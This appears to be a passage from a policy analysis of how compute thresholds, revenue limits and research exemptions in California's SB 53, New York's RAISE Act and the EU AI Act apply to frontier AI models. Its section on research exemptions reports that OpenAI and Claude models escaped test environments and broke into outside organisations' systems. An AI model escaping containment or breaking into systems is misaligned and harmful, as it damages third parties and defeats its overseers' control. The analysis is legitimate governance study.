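A company might therefore divide one training project between two subsidiaries. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't expressly add up their compute. New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover two subsidiaries that train one model in turn. SB 53's definitions contain no such phrase. A California court might well reach the same result by treating the subsidiaries as one developer, but the attorney general would have to persuade it.

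### A distilled model

Distillation shows most clearly how much can depend on what the law counts. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

operations, about a quarter of the European threshold and a thirty-seventh of California's. Now suppose that the 500-billion-parameter model wrote all 15 trillion tokens. Writing them takes

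2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25

operations, more than five times as many as the training itself.

| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also writing the text | 1.77 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also training the large model | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, barely |

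Under the Commission's guidelines, the middle row applies if the text is private. In California and New York, a developer would presumably use the top row, but the middle row would also exempt it. Counting the compute used to generate text would change the result in either state only if the developer kept a small fraction of that text. If it kept one token in seven, the large model would have had to write 105 trillion tokens, and the total would rise to about 1.08 × 10^26.

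The Commission had a reasonable argument for leaving out the large model's training compute. A developer may use the same large model to write training data for dozens of small ones, and adding the large model's full training compute to each would make even a trivial chatbot look like a frontier model. But the small models' abilities come partly from the large model's training, so leaving it out understates the compute that went into them.

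The calculation also becomes much less reliable when the large model belongs to a competitor. A company that buys 15 trillion tokens of text through a competitor's online service may not know how many active parameters the model used to generate them. The guidelines give companies a substitute figure when they modify a model of unknown size but not when they buy its output, so the company would have to make its best estimate.

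The European rules may also cover a model because its developer distilled it from one of its own covered models. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, partly because developers repeatedly use distillation and similar techniques while working on one, and it treats later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle. A compressed version of a covered model would therefore probably remain covered, however little compute the compression took. This is less clear for a small model trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, which looks more like a new model with its own main training run.

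New York came closest to an express rule on distillation with its $5 million clause, which legislators deleted in March 2026. Some commentary is therefore out of date. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes the clause as part of the act, which it was before the amendment, and as a sign that regulators were catching up with new training methods.

The lost clause on distillation would have left room for dispute over whether the cost of distillation includes writing the small model's training text. At the prices assumed earlier, $2 for 1.44 × 10^18 operations, training the small model costs about $3.8 million and writing the text costs about another $21 million. Even if the large model had been just above the frontier threshold, the clause would have covered the small one only if the cost of writing the text counted. Still, the clause would have given the attorney general a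 basis for arguing that it did.

### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can use the same formulas as developers, but with worse information. Suppose a researcher concludes from news reports and satellite pictures that a company used 25,000 to 35,000 chips for 75 to 105 days, and assumes utilisation of 30% to 50%. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the lowest figures give 4.9 × 10^25 operations and the highest give 1.6 × 10^26. Although none of the three ranges is especially wide, the highest total is more than three times the lowest, and California's threshold lies between them.

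Estimates based on architecture can be further off, because a company may announce a model's total number of parameters without the active number. If the model with 500 billion active parameters had 2 trillion in total, an outsider who put the total into the formula would get 3.6 × 10^26, four times the right answer. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission gives it only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

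Published counts of models reflect this uncertainty. The Commission uses a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be, which left nearly two-fifths of the possible cases unresolved. That figure can't be applied directly to the frontier, where companies are fewer and more closely watched, but the largest developers often keep their compute secret.

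The American laws do little to end that secrecy, because neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires developers to publish training compute when they release a model. Developers above the European threshold must give the Commission their estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how they made it. A developer that believes it is below the threshold does not have to submit anything.

Even so, a developer of a conventional model has much less room to avoid the law by changing how it describes its work than an employer in New York City does. An employer can change a score's official weight in an afternoon and leave no physical trace. A training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, produces weeks of computer logs, and often involves a cloud company with its own invoices. If a run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to leave four-fifths of them out of its count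 to fall below California's threshold. Disputes over utilisation and repeated calculations can't explain a gap that large, although they may well determine whether a run between about 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold.

A developer can stay outside the American definitions with a derived model, made by distilling a large model into a small one or by adding substantial training to another company's model, without hiding any operations. In one respect this is easier than avoiding the hiring law was for New York's employers, because the developer doesn't have to describe anything inaccurately. But it does need a large model to start from. If it uses its own frontier model, California already covers the company and requires it to report on that model, so the public mainly loses information about the smaller one. If the large model belongs to someone else, the company may have no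 duties.

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year and could suggest adopting a list like the Commission's, which would settle most of the disputes over synthetic data and merging. But a fuller list would make it harder for outsiders to verify that a company is covered. A cloud company can count the chips it rented out for a training run, but it would have much more trouble finding out which of the developer's other jobs produced text for that run, or how much of the text the developer threw away.

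## Capable models that need less training compute

Even if every developer counted its training compute honestly and by the same method, a fixed compute threshold would still become a worse guide to a model's ability over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and users can get better results from a finished model without training it further.

### Better algorithms and data

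Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

operations in three years. A developer could match one of today's frontier models with an eighth of the compute, far below California's threshold though still slightly above Europe's.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability probably falls by more than half each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews existing estimates and guesses that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

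| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10^26 ability after one year | After three years | Time until it takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The three-year figure in the bottom row is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip could perform that many operations in about a month. The highest rate surely can't last that long. If it did, compute thresholds would be useless. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip.

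Other estimates vary almost as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply the required training compute halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly 3× to 4× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gets 60× from a weighted average of its trend lines and 16× from their median.

Data are scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret. A common method is to find models that match an earlier model's scores with less compute, but this can produce very inaccurate estimates when the models were released close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that comparing xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month apart, would imply a 5^12-fold (about 244-million-fold) improvement per year.

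*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared small models with old and new designs and found that the compute saved by the new design grew with the size of the training run, from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations to 26 at 3 × 10^16. If this continues at much larger scales, a developer with a modest budget gains less from new algorithms than the average rate of progress suggests, and the compute needed for a given capability falls more slowly below the threshold than above it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

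Better training data probably helps smaller developers more than larger ones, especially when a stronger model wrote the data. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The saving looks this large partly because researchers don't count the compute used to train the larger model, and most laws don't either.

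### Compute and tools added after training

No existing compute threshold counts inference, which means running a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the regimes based on training compute and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much reasoning they do. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 49,000 tokens, it performs about 10^16, fifty times as many, while its training compute stays the same. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, found that more reasoning effort raised both the score and the cost of every model that let users adjust it.

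Users can also ask the same question many times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

This helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, but a person trying to make a toxin may not be able to tell a good recipe from nineteen bad ones.

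*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, though it adds that a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. It suggests covering models above 10^26 operations of pre-training, as well as models above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, if their developers trained them to use inference well. Such training is now so common that the proposal would work much like a single threshold of 10^24.

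Tools such as web search or a programming environment can also raise a model's performance. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K3 model scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The effect depends on the task. On a test of reasoning about images, a programming tool raised K3's score only from 81.6 to 83.4.

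*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many fine-tuning and prompting methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

A company can also run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, usually with tools. One copy might search a program for weaknesses while others test whether each weakness is real. No single copy becomes more capable, but the team can finish work that would take one agent too long. A company that builds such a team from another developer's model hasn't trained a model, so the state frontier laws don't cover it. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for computing capacity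 in general, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Measured cases from 2025 and 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI publishes it alongside estimates of training compute, where it has them.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
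| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold. Kimi K2.5 is below even the European one, yet it scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. It also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute. The last four scores are too close to rank, given their margins of error. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Grok 4 was also probably inefficient for its size, so the factor of 86 overstates the reduction in compute due to better methods.

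The low figures for Chinese models are easier to check than the high ones. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, reported that K2.5's predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

GPT-5 is the most awkward case for California's definition. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than the model before it, a first for the GPT series. Reasoning training explains the drop, because it let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the article's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

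If the estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right, GPT-5 was not a "frontier model" under SB 53, although it was OpenAI's flagship. The law was not yet in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If it had been, OpenAI could have released the model without the transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights, the numbers needed to run or modify the model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that K3 rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but SemiAnalysis gives no figure for its total training compute. By the usual formula, K3 would have passed the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what K2 used, and California's after about 160 trillion. K3 is therefore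 probably near or above the European threshold, and below the Californian one unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of data or reinforcement learning.

K3's capabilities are disputed. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* puts it at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six, and argues that its benchmark results flatter it because Moonshot ran them at maximum reasoning effort and had probably trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs. Still, a preliminary and unofficial index score placed K3 between two Claude models that Anthropic released in February and April 2026. In Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, described efficiency as a necessity because the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute". She was describing a shortage of chips and did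 not suggest that Moonshot was trying to stay below a legal threshold.

### Why the leading developers are still above the line

The training compute of notable models has also been growing, by about 4.1× a year according to a trend that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be above 10^26 operations by 2026, before the steep rise to 2030 that Maldonado cites. On this evidence, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, even as more capable models appear below it.

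Frontier developers generally use efficiency gains to build better models. Suppose one developer uses four times as much compute each year while its methods become ten times as efficient. Its models improve as much as if it had increased compute fortyfold with the old methods. A competitor that stays at 9 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, gets only the tenfold gain. It can soon match last year's frontier model, but by then frontier developers have better ones.

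GPT-5 doesn't quite fit this pattern, and it isn't the only model that doesn't. Epoch AI noted in the same article that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would put them below 10^26. Epoch AI considered this temporary. Reasoning training used so little compute at first that developers could expand it quickly, but at that pace it would soon take up a large share of total compute, which would then have to grow again. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

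Spending since then supports them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's total. A company with that budget would probably pass the threshold at some point unless it deliberately avoided doing so. This was less clear in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

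SB 53 also defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that crosses the threshold once apparently remains covered even if its later models are smaller.

Smaller developers can narrow the gap but probably can't close it through efficiency alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It argues that new algorithms spread in both directions, so they don't favour the poorer company much. Training on a stronger model's outputs does favour the poorer company, and might cut the compute it needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. By September 2026 the best model on the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, about ten points above the Claude models nearest to Kimi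 K3.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that such thresholds will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also worry that a developer might stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation and release a more error-prone model. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where a better model is worth far more than the cost of reporting.

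Defenders mostly concede that compute measures risk poorly. Pistillo and Villalobos say laws use it mainly because it is a convenient, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone has tested them. *The role of compute thresholds* treats it as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a way to update the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, while acknowledging that the law might miss some powerful models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn themselves want a clear rule, since they think a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some researchers would combine compute with other measures.

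The filter argument is reasonable, but it works much better for harmless models above the threshold, which later tests can clear, than for dangerous models below it, for which SB 53 requires no later test. The argument is stronger in Europe, because the European Commission can individually designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

Updating the threshold is also difficult because legislators have to choose between goals that require opposite changes. They would have to raise it to keep covering only the handful of companies at the frontier, but lower it to keep covering today's dangerous abilities. At Ho's central estimate, covering those abilities would mean lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 by late 2029, and Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above 10^23.

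SB 53's purpose supports lowering the threshold. The law concerns catastrophes, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a competitor has built a more capable model. The legislature partly recognised this, writing in the law's findings that models "behind the frontier" may also pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

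Defenders reasonably reply that if the first companies to reach a dangerous ability must report on it, governments and other companies have some months to prepare before cheaper models catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is enough time to repair some software but hardly enough to pass a law. A leading company's report also covers only that company's safeguards. *On Kimi K3* found no explicit safeguards against misuse in K3, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

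Drift is therefore unlikely to exempt the leading developers from these laws, though it may let them release some efficient models without a report. The main risk is that the laws will miss developers a few months behind them, particularly under the American threshold of 10^26. Europe's lower threshold probably still covers some of those companies, but the training compute for Kimi K2.5 was already below it in January 2026.

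## Revenue limits, research exemptions and internal use

A developer's reporting duties can depend on how much it earned last year, whether it calls its work research, and whether outsiders can use its model, even though the model's abilities don't depend on any of these facts.

### Revenue

SB 53's $500 million limit applies to a developer's gross revenues in "the preceding calendar year", and money from investors is not revenue. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion in 2026 and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the prices assumed earlier, the training costs about $278 million, less than a tenth of the money raised. The laboratory's sales then grow quickly.

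| Year | Revenue that year | Revenue that counts | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 million | None (2025) | Smaller |
| 2027 | $350 million | $20 million (2026) | Smaller |
| 2028 | $1.2 billion | $350 million (2027) | Smaller |
| 2029 | $2 billion | $1.2 billion (2028) | Large |

The laboratory could pass $500 million in revenue in May 2028 and keep its lighter duties until January 1, 2029. Until then, it does not have to produce a safety framework, risk summaries or reports on internal use, but it must still file the basic report on each new model, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. The honesty rule gives it a reason to say little, because it can lawfully say nothing about its testing but would break the law if it announced that it tests whether every model can help with biological weapons and then didn't.

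The laboratory also must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The attorney general can't fine a smaller developer for retaliation, but employees can sue. The enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lets a court order the employer to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. These provisions protect only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A laboratory with no safety staff may have no such employees, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

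SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a company with $2 billion in revenue can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training to a subsidiary. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The rule can also make a developer large because of revenue unrelated to AI. If one holding company controls both a frontier developer with no sales and a furniture chain with $600 million in revenue, the developer counts as large.

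SB 53 doesn't define "control". The law firm Steptoe suggests that affiliates could include major investors. Under the law's wording, an investor would count as an affiliate only if it controlled the laboratory, so a fund with a 10% stake and no special rights presumably wouldn't. An investor with 40% of the shares and half the board seats would be harder to classify.

A real spin-off, after which nobody controls both companies, could therefore change the result, but it isn't clear how soon. If the companies separate on January 2, the laboratory could argue that its former parent is no longer an affiliate, and the attorney general could answer that it was one during the calendar year that counts.

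A licensing deal could keep a laboratory under the revenue limit without any change of ownership. Suppose customers would pay $900 million a year for access to a laboratory's model. If the laboratory sells to them directly, it counts as a large developer the following year. If an unrelated software company sells the access and passes on 40%, the laboratory may record only $360 million in revenue and stay under the limit. The software company isn't a frontier developer because it didn't train the model, so neither company has to publish a safety framework. The laboratory might choose this deal just because the software company already has the customers.

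Having a foreign parent makes less difference, because the definition of an affiliate has no geographical limit and a parent's worldwide revenue should therefore count. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) also reads SB 53 as covering companies based elsewhere if they make their models available to users in California. But California officials may have trouble finding out what a private foreign company earns or who controls it.

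Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports concern that companies will structure their operations to stay below the limit. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a frontier developer doing so, and the incentive looks weak. In the licensing example, the laboratory gives up $540 million in sales to avoid paperwork and fines of at most $1 million per violation. Postponing a contract from December to January is much cheaper, but it would delay the requirements for a growing company by only a year.

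Still, a revenue limit, like the hiring law, can treat identical systems differently. Two laboratories could own identical models, and one would have to provide a full safety framework while the other provided only a page of basic facts. But an employer in New York City can change a score's official weight at no cost, whereas a laboratory usually has to give up income or control to get under a revenue limit.

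### Research and testing in Europe

The EU AI Act has no revenue limit, but it has several exclusions for research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, as product legislation, built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". What a developer does before either event may therefore fall outside the act:

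- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer markets a model or system or puts it into service. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.
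- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Some lawyers think the act doesn't cover these events. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

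The European Commission has given at least three answers about how the EU's AI Act applies before a model is released, and they are not fully consistent. It told Soares that the duties of companies with advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

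The official's version is the easiest to defend politically but probably the weakest in law. Coverage depends on a test's result, so a developer can't know in advance whether the act applies. A developer that becomes covered only when its model escapes also can't comply with a duty to assess risks beforehand.

The lifecycle argument avoids this problem and works well for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but it is less helpful for a model that the developer never meant to release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates the duties a developer has before releasing a covered model from the question of whether the act covers an internal model at all. The distinction matters because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be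 Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out.

The exception for real-world testing might also help the Commission, because a model that breaks into a real company is plainly no longer confined to a laboratory. But OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they did not choose to test their models on outsiders. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. This is persuasive as an account of the act's purpose, but it leaves open which provision covers them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said the act would need updating if the exemption were as broad as some suggest. He said the Commission's promise of case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty".

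The Commission began talks with both companies in July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by December 6. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing proceedings against both companies for December or possibly January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a theory that seems to depend on the lifecycle argument.

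The Commission already treats some escapes from test environments as reportable. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

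If Scannell is right, a developer can keep a model outside the act for as long as it doesn't release the model and describes the work as development. Releasing a model doesn't change what it can do. The developer loses sales by holding the model back, but a model can be very valuable to a developer that never sells it.

### Models that only staff use

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, and they may never release some of these models.

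In Europe, such a model's legal status may depend on how staff use it. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This reading is not binding. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the act covers internal use, but argues that it probably does, unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research and development.

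Suppose a developer has one unreleased model and considers three uses for it:

- Researchers use it only to design experiments. The developer has a good argument that the act doesn't apply, though *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the line between scientific and commercial aims is often blurred.
- Engineers use it to keep the company's public chatbot running. If the chatbot couldn't operate without this work, the Commission would probably consider the model covered.
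- The personnel department uses it to screen applicants for an office in Dublin. This affects people's rights in the EU, so the Commission would again probably consider it covered.

This is the closest parallel to New York City's hiring law in any of the frontier rules. The model is the same in all three cases, and the company's status depends on how it uses the model, which outsiders can't see. The company could keep its status by using a separate, weaker model in the personnel department.

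California's legislators addressed internal use directly in SB 53. The bill's successive versions, reproduced by GovBuddy, show that late in the process, while narrowing much of the rest of the bill, they added a duty to report on internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the framework must also cover the checks a company makes before using a model extensively in-house.

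| Event | California, large developer | California, smaller developer | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run begins | Safety framework required | No report | Notice within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 operations, if the act covers the model |
| Staff start using the model | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | No report | Disputed; may depend on the use |
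| Critical or serious incident | Report within 15 days, even before release | Report within 15 days, even before release | Report without undue delay, if the act covers the model |
| Public release | Public report with risk summaries | Public report with basic facts | Act applies |

New York's amended RAISE Act should treat internal use much as California's law does from January 2027, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York. A developer that builds and uses a model only in California would have to report on it there but not in New York.

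California's rules also have gaps. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may then be violating its own framework. The developer can also propose a different schedule for sending summaries, if it is reasonable. SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

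A developer must publish the report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. If a developer gives an unreleased model to 40 security companies, which use it both to protect their customers and to send back comments, the developer might call the arrangement an evaluation and publish nothing, though it would have to publish a report if it called the same arrangement an early release. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

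California's rules on internal use also depend on the revenue limit. A laboratory that uses its best model only internally earns nothing from selling it, so it is more likely to stay below $500 million. The laboratory with $3 billion from investors could train a model above 10^26 operations, let its staff run thousands of copies to build a stronger one, and release neither. California would not require it to produce a safety framework, a public report or a summary of internal risks. It would not have to tell the state that either model existed unless a critical safety incident occurred.

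## Capability thresholds that developers assess themselves

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but the company decides which abilities make a model dangerous and how to tell whether a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs extra safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards it needs.

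### How OpenAI classified one model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), explains how OpenAI reached that decision.

The framework defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI can't test this directly without letting the model attack real companies. It therefore studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

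| Skill | Test | Weakness that OpenAI acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced security flaws | Professional "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a program to find a hidden text | Covers isolated skills and scripted routes |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios in simulated networks | The targets aren't hardened, and the networks are tidier than real ones |
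| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | Leaves out operating systems, where flaws matter more |

OpenAI also had to decide what counts as success. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a scenario still has about an 81% chance of passing it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

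If OpenAI required success in half the attempts, the same model would almost never pass. The lenient rule is more cautious because a patient attacker may need only one success. OpenAI also counts a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model can't appear harmless just by refusing.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI regards high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and its internal Safety Advisory Group and its leaders weigh them against other evidence. The security company Irregular tested the model separately and found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI could have used this result to defend a lower rating, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had the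 ability.

Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of attacks, recorded strikes against suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

### What California and the EU require

SB 53 doesn't define a dangerous level of any ability. According to the official digest on CalMatters' website, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as national and international standards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the aim as greater transparency in how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

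But the law does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI first published its framework voluntarily in December 2023, but California's attorney general can now seek to fine the company for breaking it.

This gives developers a reason to make weak or vague promises. Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold at a model's ability to disable a national power grid without human help. The company could release many dangerous models without triggering its safeguards and still follow its framework. The main deterrent is that employees, customers and journalists can read the framework.

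The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is somewhat stricter. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose how much risk they will accept, but they must divide risks into measurable tiers based on capabilities before they assess the model. This prevents them from loosening the criteria after a finished model fails them.

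The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how a developer should assess a model before releasing it. The developer compares each risk with its tiers, lowers the estimate to account for its safeguards, and adds a safety margin for weak tests and for users who get around those safeguards. It should release the model only if every risk is then acceptable. Fixing the tiers in advance prevents the developer from changing them later, but it doesn't prevent lenient tiers or help much if people disagree about what the wording means.

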